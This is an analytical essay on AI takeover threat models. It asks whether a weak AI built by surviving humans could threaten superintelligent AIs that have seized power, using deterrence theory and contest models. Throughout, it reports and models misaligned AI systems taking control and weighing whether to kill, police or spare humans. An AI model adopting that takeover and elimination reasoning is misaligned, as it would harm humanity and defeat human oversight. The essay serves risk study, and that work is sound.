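# Could a weaker newcomer AI threaten superintelligent incumbents without catching up?

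## What does it mean to threaten without catching up?

Most writing on long-term AI risk concerns the point at which AI systems become more powerful than people, but some considers what might happen afterwards. Suppose very capable AI systems already hold most of the world's power, and humans then build one more AI, far weaker than the others. Could it still do enough harm to matter? The answer affects whether a powerful AI would have any reason to fear a surviving humanity. People who study this question borrow heavily from research on conflict between unequal states.

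The newcomer would arise in a world where AI systems run most factories, power stations, ports and data centers, as well as the police and armed forces. This could have happened without a war. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how to detect AI systems slipping out of human control, describes a gradual route in which each improvement in AI further reduces people's influence over their own institutions. In this world, humans survive in large numbers, and they farm, trade and keep some computing power. A group of engineers gathers a few thousand old chips in a warehouse and trains a new AI on them. It writes software and designs molecules better than any of the engineers, but it is slower, has fewer resources and is less well informed than the incumbent AI systems.

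In this report, the newcomer is the new system and the incumbents are the established ones. There may be one incumbent or a great many. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of AI beyond human level, outlines both a huge collective of near-identical agents and a market of very different specialists. Catching up would mean roughly matching the incumbents in capability and resources, which the newcomer never does in this scenario.

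The warehouse is less far-fetched than it sounds. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and better algorithms together cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. If that held, a job that takes a billion dollars of computing today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand in ten. The incumbents would enjoy the same savings, and they start with far more hardware, so cheaper computing need not narrow the gap at all. What it does raise is the newcomer's absolute ability, and some kinds of damage may depend on that alone. (The incumbents could also just confiscate the chips.)

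The claim in dispute is that a weaker newcomer could threaten the incumbents anyway, because a threat requires only the means to do serious damage. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a related point in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he remarked that the next superintelligence humans build could in principle be a problem for the first. It is harder to argue that a much weaker newcomer would be a problem. The opposing claim is that superior systems would notice the warehouse and absorb its product or block whatever it tried, with almost no effort. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, took roughly this view of very powerful AI in a reply to Soares. The idea of threatening without catching up predates both of them. In 2001, the political scientist Thomas Christensen wrote of China "posing problems without catching up".

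### Destroying, extorting and spoiling

A newcomer might want to destroy the incumbents, to extract concessions from them, or to spoil something they want. Here, a system "wants" whatever outcomes it acts to bring about. Arguments about the threat tend to conflate these aims, which call for quite different means.

Destroying an incumbent is the most demanding kind of threat. An AI can leave exact copies of itself on other machines, memory included, so destroying a data center does not eliminate an AI that has a backup elsewhere. The newcomer would need an attack that reaches every copy, or one that ruins so many power plants and chip factories that no copy can run for long. Even this does not require the newcomer to equal the incumbents overall, only to be strong enough where it attacks. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post about hostile AI attacking a human society,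 presents what it calls a single domain theorem: if an attacker can win in just one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, then good defenses everywhere else do not help. This is close to true by definition, so the threat depends on whether such a domain exists when the defenders are more capable than the attacker.

Winning concessions takes less destruction but much more communication. The newcomer might demand a protected territory for its builders or a share of the incumbents' computing power. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling called the asset that makes such demands possible the power to hurt, meaning the ability to inflict losses on an opponent. A party can have this power without any prospect of defeating that opponent. Schelling contrasted it with brute force, where opposing strengths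 can cancel out, as when a larger army stops a smaller one. Losses don't cancel out this way, since demolishing the warehouse would not bring back a power grid that the newcomer had already wrecked. The incumbents' strength could still make the newcomer afraid to act, and Schelling acknowledged that how much each side can hurt the other in return affects whether anyone believes the threat.

His conditions for successful coercion are demanding, though. Whoever makes the threat must know what the other side treasures. The other side must understand which behavior will bring on the harm and believe that giving way will avert it. The two sides' interests also cannot be wholly opposed, or there is no bargain that both prefer to a fight. To meet these conditions, the newcomer has to reveal some of what it can do to opponents who very much want to find it, and its weapon has to remain usable afterward.

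*Would concentration of power be bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers North Korea as a model. The United States has overwhelming conventional superiority, yet it cannot impose its preferences at will, because a nuclear exchange that it "won" would still destroy too much that Americans value. The example shows that deterrence can survive an enormous gap in wealth and arms. But North Korea had a state, a territory and decades to build its arsenal. The engineers in the warehouse would have to get from nothing to a usable weapon while the side they meant to deter was watching.

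A newcomer could also act as a spoiler, ruining an outcome or a shared resource for others without winning control of it, as a wedding guest could by setting off the sprinklers. This requires access to the target and some way of ruining it. The newcomer doesn't need to explain itself, find backups, or survive the act. If the incumbents were counting on one large, fragile project, a single well-placed failure might be enough to ruin it.

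*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a country that bids for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage keeps that country from having the AI without giving it to the saboteur. The proposal concerns great powers, which are far closer to equals than the newcomer and the incumbents would be, so it illustrates the newcomer's aim better than its chance of success. It also shows how spoiling turns into extortion, because a party that announces in advance what it will ruin, and under what conditions, is bargaining.

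### Four terms, and some arithmetic

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, requiring a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. They add that even such a system would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, since physics and the inherent difficulty of some computations limit any mind. An incumbent could therefore have a weakness that a newcomer could exploit, though these limits don't prove that it does. A weaker newcomer might itself be superintelligent by human standards and still be too far behind the incumbents to catch up.

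The resource ratio is the incumbents' resources divided by the newcomer's. A supermarket chain with a thousand stores has a resource ratio of about 1,000 against a grocer with one.

The offense-defense balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. If a $40 bolt cutter opens every bicycle lock that costs less than $150, the balance favors the thief. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on AI and cyberattacks, traces the term to strategic and military studies, where scholars used it to discuss armies and territory long before anyone applied it to software.

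A technology is offense-dominant when attacking takes far fewer resources than the defense that would stop it. In his original preface, which Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026) reproduces, Schelling notes that a house takes several man-years to build, but any delinquent with a box of matches can burn it down in an hour. Some technologies favor defense instead. With good encryption, a phone can instantly lock a message that an eavesdropper could not read after years of work. So it makes little sense to ask whether technology in general favors attackers. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* finds that the balance varies by domain, and nobody knows what it will be for technologies that have not been invented yet.

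Offense-dominance alone doesn't guarantee that a weaker newcomer can threaten the incumbents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the newcomer has 1 unit of resources, the incumbents have 1,000,000, and stopping an attack takes a thousand times the resources needed to mount it. This technology strongly favors offense, but if the incumbents know where the attack will fall, they can stop one that uses everything the newcomer has with a thousandth of their own resources.

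Now suppose the incumbents don't know. They have 10,000 vital sites, and each needs 1,000 units of protection. They would need 10 million units, ten times what they have, even though the newcomer has not become any stronger. The forum post on multipolar AI calls this the "many-to-one" problem, because the defender must secure many points while the attacker needs only one. If the incumbents could watch the warehouse closely, they would again need far fewer units. Much of the disagreement is about how much they could see and how many vital points they would have.

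### Serious to whom?

None of the three aims can succeed unless the damage is serious by the incumbents' own values. Human intuitions are a poor guide to this. The loss of a city would be among the worst events in human history, but incumbents with no interest in people or buildings might see it as a small fall in industrial output. Schelling noted that a driver who threatens a collision can make another driver yield, but that the same threat is useless against an unmanned vehicle. An incumbent with backups everywhere and no attachment to any particular machine would resemble that vehicle in some respects, but it would still have something to lose if the newcomer could set back its goals.

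Incumbents that care about human welfare may be easier to threaten than indifferent ones, because the newcomer could hold any human settlement hostage, including those of its own builders.

Whether a newcomer could do "serious damage" depends on which incumbents it faces and what they are trying to achieve. For example, a newcomer could plausibly cause some delay, and an incumbent that hopes to gather resources across the universe would permanently lose access to some galaxies as a result. Christiano, in the exchange under *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow a powerful AI by closer to a month than a year, and judged the resulting loss minuscule. But he also pointed out that when powerful AI systems are in conflict with one another, a couple of days' lead could win one of them a much larger share of everything. So a week's delay caused by a newcomer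 might be a nuisance to a lone, secure incumbent and a grave danger to one that was racing a rival.

### Evidence about a world that does not exist

No entrenched superintelligent incumbents exist. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still described superintelligence as something yet to come. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the company's leaders would rather never build it than give up human control. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts think it could arrive as soon as next year. Even then, it would be a long way from being entrenched enough to run infrastructure such as ports.

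Current systems do not offer a small-scale version of the whole scenario either. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would let them escape human control. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated that judgment and described the evidence as concerning component abilities, such as hacking, rather than a full loss of control.

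The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from arguments, mathematical models, the record of human conflicts, and tests of today's AI. Arguments and models can represent an incumbent with a million or a billion times the newcomer's resources, but their conclusions depend on assumptions about costs and detection, and nobody has measured either for technologies that don't exist. In human history, weak parties have hurt strong ones, but both sides were always human, with much the same brains, and the stronger side usually cared about casualties. Tests of current AI measure actual attacks against actual defenses, but no laboratory has a superintelligent defender to test.

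## Why do researchers disagree about whether the newcomer would matter?

The dispute grew out of a larger one about whether a superintelligence would kill the people who built it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI completely indifferent to humans would do so. His main reason was that the AI could use the energy in sunlight and living things for something else. The newcomer was his second reason, which he thought would be enough even if the first failed.

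The argument is that the people who built the first AI could build another that causes it trouble, so the first AI has to do something about them. It could make all of its infrastructure robust against whatever humans might come up with, monitor everyone closely enough to stop every attempt even while clever people worked on getting around the monitoring, or kill them. Soares asked, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" and thought that killing them sounded much easier than either alternative.

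His argument holds if the first AI would lose more by ignoring the newcomer or guarding against it than by removing humans. He gave no figures for these losses, and he did not claim that the newcomer would win, or even that it would probably do much damage. He presented the post as a collection of basic points with nothing particularly new in it.

One commenter doubted that an incumbent would have much to fear from humans in particular, since a superintelligence would be far better than humans at building the next one. The incumbent's own successors might then be the greater danger. This may well be right, but an incumbent that worried mainly about its successors would still have reason to guard against the warehouse.

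### A trillionth of the budget

Christiano replied that the discussion needed numbers. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilization could spend far less than a trillionth of its resources and face far less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity. He put a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year for the entire species. He thought most societies would willingly spend much more than that on marginal aims, such as treating fictional characters well.

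Christiano made an exception for weaker AI. An AI only just strong enough to fight humanity might find that killing most people was the easiest way to win. He considered the benefit of doing so negligible for a very powerful AI.

Christiano did not show where his two figures came from, but another commenter in the same discussion gave part of the reasoning. This commenter argued that running several superintelligent AI police officers for every human would take little energy compared with keeping the humans alive. The police would be extra copies of machines that the AI society already used everywhere else, so nobody would have to invent anything new.

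Rough arithmetic suggests that Christiano's budget is plausible for an incumbent that has spread through the solar system. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A trillionth of that, divided among 8 billion people, is nearly 50 kilowatts each, which could power a lot of policing, given that a human body runs on about 100 watts. But the budget would be far too small for an incumbent that had only just taken over Earth's present energy supply of about 20 trillion watts, because a trillionth of that is 20 watts for the whole planet.

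Soares did not offer a competing figure and confirmed that he hadn't thought much about the question. He suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage, which would cut short any struggle over resources. Soares expected such struggles to be brief, which is in slight tension with his point about the newcomer, because an AI that can quickly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else has less reason than most to worry about a warehouse full of old chips.

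### A billion soldiers against a hundred

A separate exchange followed the researcher Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), which argued that the most straightforward way of training a very capable AI would probably end with AI systems in charge. In the comments, readers discussed whether those systems would then need to stop humans from building computers.

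One commenter thought the newcomer would not matter, because an AI with far more computing power than humans could get on Earth would easily defeat anything they trained. The commenter compared the AI to a superpower facing a technologically backward opponent, and said it would have so many options that it would not need to watch particularly closely for new AI.

A second commenter agreed that the gap would be enormous but did not know what a fight across it would look like. The commenter was confident that a hundred soldiers would be barely a nuisance to a billion in a head-on battle, but was less sure about an AI facing an opponent with a trillion times its computing power, even though the armies differ by a factor of only ten million. The battle is easier to predict because we know roughly what a soldier can do, and the hundred have to get past the billion. Nobody knows what the smaller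 AI could do with its computing power, or whether it would have to get past the larger one to cause harm.

Nine days later, the second commenter conceded that the smaller AI was unlikely to threaten the larger one's existence, but offered a better argument, that the smaller AI would still matter if dealing with it took notably more resources than killing all the humans. The commenter found it confusing to estimate the resources needed to deal with the smaller AI, but thought it might take many orders of magnitude more than killing all the humans.

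A third participant's answer was again policing, this time by small drones. Many drones would accompany each person and stop any dangerous physical action, while controls inside every computer and robot would prevent misuse. People could otherwise live as they liked, in great wealth, and the arrangement would use a tiny portion of the solar system's resources.

The second commenter doubted that such policing would hold for 10³⁶ years, a remembered estimate of how long life could continue in this universe. In that time, a genius might work out how to write an AI in their head and then find somewhere to run it that the drones had missed. Even over the 5 billion years the commenter gave the Sun, keeping the total risk to one in a billion would require a yearly risk of about one in 5 quintillion. But time also helps the incumbent, because as it spreads to other stars, a new AI built on Earth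 could reach a shrinking share of what the incumbent owns, and any single failure would do proportionally less damage.

### Pricing the three choices

The participants largely agreed that the newcomer would lose a war, but they disagreed about how much an incumbent would have to give up to be safe from it. To see why that matters, suppose the incumbent can tolerate the newcomer, police the humans who might build it, or remove those humans. The figures below express the incumbent's losses under each option as a share of everything it has or expects to get.

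If the incumbent tolerates the newcomer, its expected loss is *p* × *D*, where *p* is the chance that the newcomer does serious damage and *D* is the share of resources the incumbent would then lose. With policing, the incumbent loses the resources it spends on defenses, plus *D* times the chance of serious damage that remains. Removing humans uses up *k*, which covers the effort and any losses that people inflict while fighting back.

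This illustration assumes the newcomer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying a tenth of what the incumbent has (*p* = 0.001, *D* = 0.1). The figures for policing come from Christiano's limits, assuming a "serious inconvenience" means losing that same tenth. The value of *k* is also invented, because nobody in either exchange gave one. The last column converts each share into dollars as Christiano did, using total resources of $100 trillion a year.

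| Choice | Calculation | Share of resources | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate | 0.001 × 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | $10 billion |
| Police | 10⁻¹² + (10⁻⁹ × 0.1) | 1.01 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $10,100 |
| Remove | *k* | 10⁻¹¹ | $1,000 |

With these values, the incumbent would expect to lose about a million times less by policing the newcomer than by tolerating it. It would do better to leave the warehouse alone only if the chance of serious damage were below about one in a billion. This is a strong reason to expect incumbents to act, even against a newcomer that would almost certainly fail.

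On these figures, Christiano is right that safety costs next to nothing. But removal costs a tenth as much, and an incumbent that is indifferent to people has no reason to spend $10,100 when $1,000 will do. The newcomer therefore decides humanity's fate in this example, even though it never had much chance of hurting anyone. If the incumbent had to choose between removing people and ignoring them, a one-in-ten-billion chance of losing a tenth of its resources would be enough to make it remove them.

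The answer depends on a guess about *k*. If removing humans cost a billionth of the incumbent's resources, or $100,000 a year on the same scale, policing would cost a tenth as much. Soares thought removal would be easier, and the second commenter under Cotra's post suspected the same, but both were comparing two very small quantities that nobody has measured.

In the table, the police cost $100 a year and the remaining chance of disaster costs another $10,000. So a sensible incumbent would spend more than a trillionth of its resources on policing. It would gain by doubling the police budget even if that cut the chance of disaster by only 2 percent.

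The table also assumes a single incumbent, as Soares's post seems to do. If there were many, one that valued humans could provide the police for all of them. An incumbent that owned a thousandth of all resources could supply the full trillionth with a billionth of its own. But the others would have to trust its police, since they would share the damage if the police failed. Any one of them might also decide to remove the humans itself.

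### How much would an incumbent have to care?

In the example, policing humans costs $9,100 a year more than removing them. An incumbent would therefore choose policing if it would give up about one part in 11 billion of its resources to keep humans alive. This is why Christiano wanted to discuss whether an AI would care about humanity a tiny amount. He pointed out that a slight wish for humans to die could just as easily lead it to remove them.

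Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that a superintelligence would not necessarily make a sacrifice just because it was small. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he considered an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that Earth kept its daylight would reduce the energy the AI collects by a fraction of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. He compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, for $77.18 out of $170 billion, a request he said Arnault would refuse.

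On the scale used above, the daylight would cost $45,000 a year, more than four times as much as policing. At this stage, daylight would give an indifferent incumbent a bigger reason to remove people than any AI they might build, and it would remove them even if the newcomer were harmless. Yudkowsky's figure also falls within the range that Christiano guessed for what an AI could gain by killing humans, from a trillionth to a billionth of its resources. So they roughly agree on how much an AI would give up by sparing humanity, and they disagree about whether it would want to.

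Ryan Greenblatt considered a scenario in which misaligned AI systems, ones that act egregiously against their developers' intentions, had seized effectively all power. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he described as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, he estimated a roughly 85 percent chance that these systems would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. They might care a little about human survival themselves, or they might expect someone else, such as aliens they meet later, to reward them for keeping humans alive.

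Greenblatt gave about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay would matter a lot to it, or several AI systems might be racing to expand and unable to agree on a pause. An AI might also never get around to acting on the motive, as human organizations neglect trivial goals that would take little effort but are unrelated to their main work. This left him with roughly a 70 percent chance that a slight motive would exist and suffice. One reader who liked the reasoning still put the chance of the AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

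Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that by default humans will lose control of any superhuman AI they build. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, they argue that an AI's concern for humans would have to be of precisely the right kind. An AI whose training had instilled some humanlike values would not necessarily hold the full set of human values at a low priority and act on them once it had satisfied its other goals. It might have learned something different that resembled human values only in training.

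Soares had made a similar point to Christiano. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expected it to build an optimized imitation of them instead of keeping the originals. He suggested that humans who set out to preserve nature might likewise alter it heavily, for instance to stop wild animals from suffering. Concern for an imitation would not offset any of the extra $9,100 in the table.

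Even if the incumbents have the right kind of concern for humans, the newcomer might never be built. Greenblatt noted that an AI with only a very slight motive to keep people alive might let the oceans boil and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which might take only about a trillionth of its resources. People in either condition could hardly assemble the chips the newcomer would need. They could build it only if the incumbents left them some freedom as well as their lives, which would take somewhat more goodwill.

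### Incumbents that are not yet secure

An incumbent's slight concern for humans protects them much less while its hold on power is incomplete. Greenblatt suggested that an AI that had taken over without total dominance, and still faced at least a slight threat from humans, might improve its odds of keeping power by killing most of them. He thought that extremely small motives to spare people would do little to reduce these deaths, although they could prevent deaths from industrial expansion. A strong motive could greatly reduce both.

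Researchers can reach different conclusions from the same calculation by using different numbers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a recently established incumbent faces a 5 percent chance of losing half its resources to a human-built AI. If it tolerates that risk, its expected loss is 0.025 of its resources. Policing humans would use 0.005 and leave a 1 percent risk, for a total expected loss of 0.01. If removing humans would use 0.002, the incumbent would choose policing only if it valued their survival at more than 0.008 of its resources. That is nearly 90 million times as much as the secure incumbent needed to value it. Greenblatt classes anything above a thousandth as a large motive and gives it perhaps a 30 percent chance, but a motive of exactly a thousandth would be well below the 0.008 required here.

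But an incumbent this weak may also need people. The research group AI Impacts pointed out that an AI that killed all humans before it could run its entire supply chain alone would risk destroying itself too. Making chips, for example, takes a long chain of specialized suppliers. If removing humans brought even a one-in-ten chance of total collapse, that would add 0.1 to *k* and make policing the better choice by a wide margin. Greenblatt also allowed that sparing people might be useful to an AI for a time, for example to keep human allies.

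The danger to humans would therefore be greatest in a middle period, when the incumbent no longer needs them but would still have to use substantial resources to contain them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, also places the remaining risk of extinction in a transitional period. Its author expects that afterward even a slight regard for human welfare would probably let people live well on a small share of resources, though they could not regain power.

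How long the middle period lasts depends on the order in which an incumbent gains its abilities. If it could watch everyone before it could make its own chips, there might be no such period. If it could make chips first, there could be years in which a single warehouse gave it a real reason to kill everyone. Christiano and Soares could both be right about different dates, because Christiano's figure of a trillionth applies to a civilization with plenty of resources to spare, whereas Soares was writing about a humanity that had just built its first superintelligence.

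An indifferent incumbent that could remove people more easily than police them would probably have done so long before the engineers in the warehouse collected the chips. Since the engineers are alive, the incumbents they face probably still depend on people, value them a little, or find them very easy to control. An incumbent that depended on people or valued them would hesitate to answer the newcomer with a massacre. One that could easily control people would not need a massacre if its policing were as effective as it believed.

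## When can a much weaker side seriously hurt a stronger one?

For most of history, a side had to win a war before it could inflict its worst harm on the enemy's people. Schelling attributed this to geography and technology. Armies stood in front of the countries they defended, and an attacker who got far past them had usually more or less won already. In the First World War, the Allies had to beat the German army before they could do decisive harm to German civilians. Nuclear weapons changed this because missiles can fly over an army, so a country with no hope of winning can still ruin its enemy's cities.

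A weaker side can hurt an opponent it can't defeat only if it has some way around that opponent's strength. It can use missiles, or it can live among its targets, as rebels do in civil wars. Schelling described how French troops in Algeria repeatedly tried and failed to separate the nationalists from their victims. A newcomer AI that shared power lines and data networks with the incumbents would have some of the same advantage.

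The weaker side's weapon must also do enough harm once it gets through. Germany's V-2 rockets reached Britain, but Schelling noted that they had no payload destructive enough to make the trip worthwhile. The Confederacy hoped to devastate enough Union territory to bargain for independence, but it never had the means. Even a sufficiently destructive weapon may be destroyed before anyone can use it. Schelling compared this to a gunfight in which each man is able to kill the other, but only the slower one dies.

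To gain anything by threats, the newcomer would need a real chance of getting an attack past the incumbents' defenses. Economists have simple models of that chance, whose results differ in instructive ways.

### The contest formula

A contest success function is a formula that turns each side's effort into a probability of winning. The standard one, which Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) use in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, gives an attack on a single point this chance of success:

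*a*ᵐ / (*a*ᵐ + *d*ᵐ)

Here *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is the defense at that point, and *m* is how strictly effort decides the result. If *m* is 0, each side is equally likely to win, whatever its effort. If *m* is 1, the attacker's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If *m* is very large, the side that makes slightly more effort almost always wins.

Suppose *m* is 1 and the newcomer puts its single unit of effort into attacking one of the incumbents' 1,000 vital points. The incumbents don't know which one, so they defend all of them equally.

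| Incumbents' total defense | Defense at each point | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units, divided among the points | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 units, divided | 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| 10¹² units, divided | 10⁹ | about one in a billion |
| 1,000 units that protect every point at once | 1,000 | about 0.1% |

When the incumbents divide 1,000 units, a thousand times what the newcomer uses, they still lose half the time. In the last row, they put the same 1,000 units into something that works everywhere, which makes them as safe as a budget a thousand times larger would. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) calls this an infrastructure investment and gives the example of a high-tech command center that serves every battlefield with the resources needed to serve one.

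A software patch takes about as much work to write for one machine as for a million. AI incumbents would presumably do much of their defending with software, so they might rarely have to divide their effort in the way that makes the first row alarming. But if a patch contained a mistake, they would have installed the same weakness everywhere they used it. Physical defenses are harder to share because each site, such as a power station, needs its own guards and fences.

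### How much does effort decide?

If *m* is small, the incumbents' advantage at the point of attack matters less than it seems. This table shows the newcomer's chance of success for different values of *m*, with the defense at that point given as a multiple of the attack.

| Defense ÷ attack | *m* = 0.1 | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 3% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
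| 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.1% | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
| 10¹² | 6% | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10²⁴ |

At a ratio of a million to one, the newcomer has practically no chance if *m* is 1 but is a serious danger if *m* is 0.1. People who disagree about whether a lucky attack could succeed may therefore agree about the incumbents' strength and only be assuming different values of *m*.

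A value as low as 0.1 is hard to believe for most kinds of fighting. The formula treats both sides alike, so incumbents that attacked the warehouse with a million times the effort of its defenders would fail one time in five. Nobody expects a million soldiers attacking one to fail that often. Such a low value is easier to believe where the result depends mostly on something neither side controls, such as the weather.

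The formula also never gives a chance of exactly zero, even for an ant attacking a tank. When a calculation like this produces a one-in-a-billion risk, the choice of formula guaranteed that the risk would be above zero, and the inputs determined only its size.

### A thousand tries

A newcomer with a 0.1 percent chance of success per attempt will probably succeed at least once if it can make 1,000 independent attempts. The chance that they all fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent, which leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Even if the chance per attempt is one in a billion, a thousand attempts raise the risk to about one in a million.

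But a thousand full attempts cost a thousand units, and the newcomer has only one. What happens if it cuts that unit into a thousand pieces? Against points with a defense of 1,000 units each, the answer depends on *m* again:

- If *m* is 1, each small attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, and together they come to 0.1 percent. The newcomer gains nothing by splitting its effort.
- If *m* is 0.5, one big attempt succeeds about 3 percent of the time, while a thousand small ones give a 63 percent chance of at least one success.
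- If *m* is 2, splitting is a mistake. It lowers the chance from one in a million to one in a billion.

So a weak attacker should make many small attempts where luck matters a lot and put all its effort into one attempt where it doesn't. Splitting effort only helps up to a point, because a real attack takes some minimum effort. An unfinished computer virus, for example, does nothing. Without that minimum, any *m* below 1 would let the newcomer get as close to certain success as it liked by dividing its effort among enough attempts.

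The attempts would also have to be independent, and a competent defender would try to prevent that. Suppose the incumbents learn from every failed attack, so that each attempt is half as likely to succeed as the one before. The newcomer's overall chance of success is then about 0.2 percent, even if it tries forever. Or suppose that after each failure the incumbents have a 10 percent chance of tracing the attack back to the warehouse and shutting it down. The newcomer then gets about ten attempts on average, and its overall chance is about 1 percent.

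Attempts can also be linked if the 0.1 percent figure reflects our uncertainty about whether the incumbents' defenses have any hole at all. In that case, either the first attack gets through or none ever will, so a thousand attempts are no better than one. Attempts are closer to independent when unconnected groups of people make them in different places by different methods, so incumbents have reason to worry more about a large free human population than about any one warehouse.

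A newcomer could also learn from its failures, but it would have to learn faster than far more capable opponents who see the same failures.

### When one loss is enough

The calculations so far treated the incumbents' defense as fixed. A sensible defender would decide how much to spend on defense based on what it could lose and what the attacker is likely to do. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) works this out for a weakest-link defense, where the defender suffers a severe loss if any one of its vital points falls. The classic example is a system of dikes around an island.

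In their model, the attacker and defender choose their spending at the same moment, and the raffle formula with *m* = 1 settles each point separately. The defender gets a prize worth *V* to it if it holds all *n* points. The attacker gets a prize worth *v* to it if it takes at least one. Each unit of effort costs both sides the same. Provided *V* is at least *n* − 1 times *v*, the defender spends *V*/*v* times as much as the attacker at every point, and it holds all of them with probability

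(*V* / (*V* + *v*))ⁿ

A defender that must hold every target is more likely to fail as the number of targets grows, because its chances of holding each one are multiplied together. A laboratory experiment by Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta used four targets, and in one treatment the prize was worth 200 to the defender and 40 to the attacker. In theory, the defender in that treatment outspends the attacker five to one at every target and still loses at least one target 52 percent of the time.

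With 1,000 vital points, the attacker's chances look like this:

| Defender's prize ÷ attacker's prize | Chance that at least one point falls |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 500 | 82% |

In the last row, which falls below the threshold of *n* − 1, the defender no longer expects to gain anything from defending, and about half the time it leaves every point unprotected. Clark and Konrad found that this happens even if the defender has an advantage at each point, as long as there are enough points.

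In the top row, the incumbents spend about 1,000 times what success is worth to the newcomer, but that spending is only 0.1 percent of what they are protecting. It would be well worth it for them, though it is far more than the trillionth of its resources that Christiano thought an advanced civilization would need to spend.

The outcome in this model depends on how much each side values success, and the model does not include the ratio of their resources. A newcomer bent on revenge might value success as highly as the incumbents value everything they own, but it could still lack the resources to attack effectively. With 1,000 points and equal prizes, it would have to spend about 0.04 percent of the value of the incumbents' entire network. If it had a millionth of their wealth, it would need several hundred times more than it had.

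Real attackers may not behave as the theory predicts. With *m* = 1, an attacker does best by spreading its effort over every target, because the first unit spent at a target adds more than the second. But more than half the time, the students in the experiment attacked at most one target, and they attacked all four less than a quarter of the time. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people find it natural to concentrate on one target when one success is enough. The 96 students were playing for small sums, so this is weak evidence about how an AI would choose, but it does suggest that an incumbent should not count on its attackers following the theory.

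### Colonel Blotto and the point of no hope

The raffle formula always leaves the weaker side a chance, but that side can have none in an older model, the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921. Two commanders secretly divide fixed armies among *n* battlefields. Whoever sends more troops to a battlefield is certain to win it, as in the contest formula with an infinitely large *m*. Each commander wants to win as many battlefields as possible, and leftover troops are worth nothing.

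The economist Brian Roberson solved the game for armies of unequal size, and Kovenock and Roberson summarize the solution. With *n* battlefields, if the stronger army is less than *n*/2 times the size of the weaker one, the weaker side wins on average a share of the battlefields equal to half the ratio of its army's size to the stronger army's. On 1,000 battlefields, a side outnumbered 100 to 1 wins five on average.

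The weaker side does this by concentrating its troops on about ten battlefields, which it picks at random, so it leaves each battlefield empty 99 percent of the time. The stronger side cannot tell which ten are in danger, so it has to put some troops on every battlefield. Where the two armies meet, each wins about half the time.

The weaker side does far worse in more lopsided games. *Errata*, Roberson's (2010) correction to the original article, restates the result for these games. On 1,000 battlefields, a side outnumbered 800 to 1 can expect to win only 0.4 of a battlefield. At 1,000 to 1 it wins nothing, because the stronger side can match the weaker side's whole force on every battlefield at once.

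A newcomer that needed only one success could do better than these averages suggest. Suppose it throws everything at one vital point, chosen at random. The incumbents can match its full strength at only as many points as the resource ratio, so its chance of hitting an unprotected one is at least

1 − (resource ratio ÷ number of vital points)

With 1,000 vital points, a newcomer outmatched 100 to 1 has a 90 percent chance, and one outmatched 800 to 1 has a 20 percent chance. At 1,000 to 1 or worse, the chance is zero, whereas the raffle formula still gave 0.1 percent at a million to one. If strength decides everything, the newcomer has a chance only if the number of vital points is greater than the ratio of the incumbents' resources to its own.

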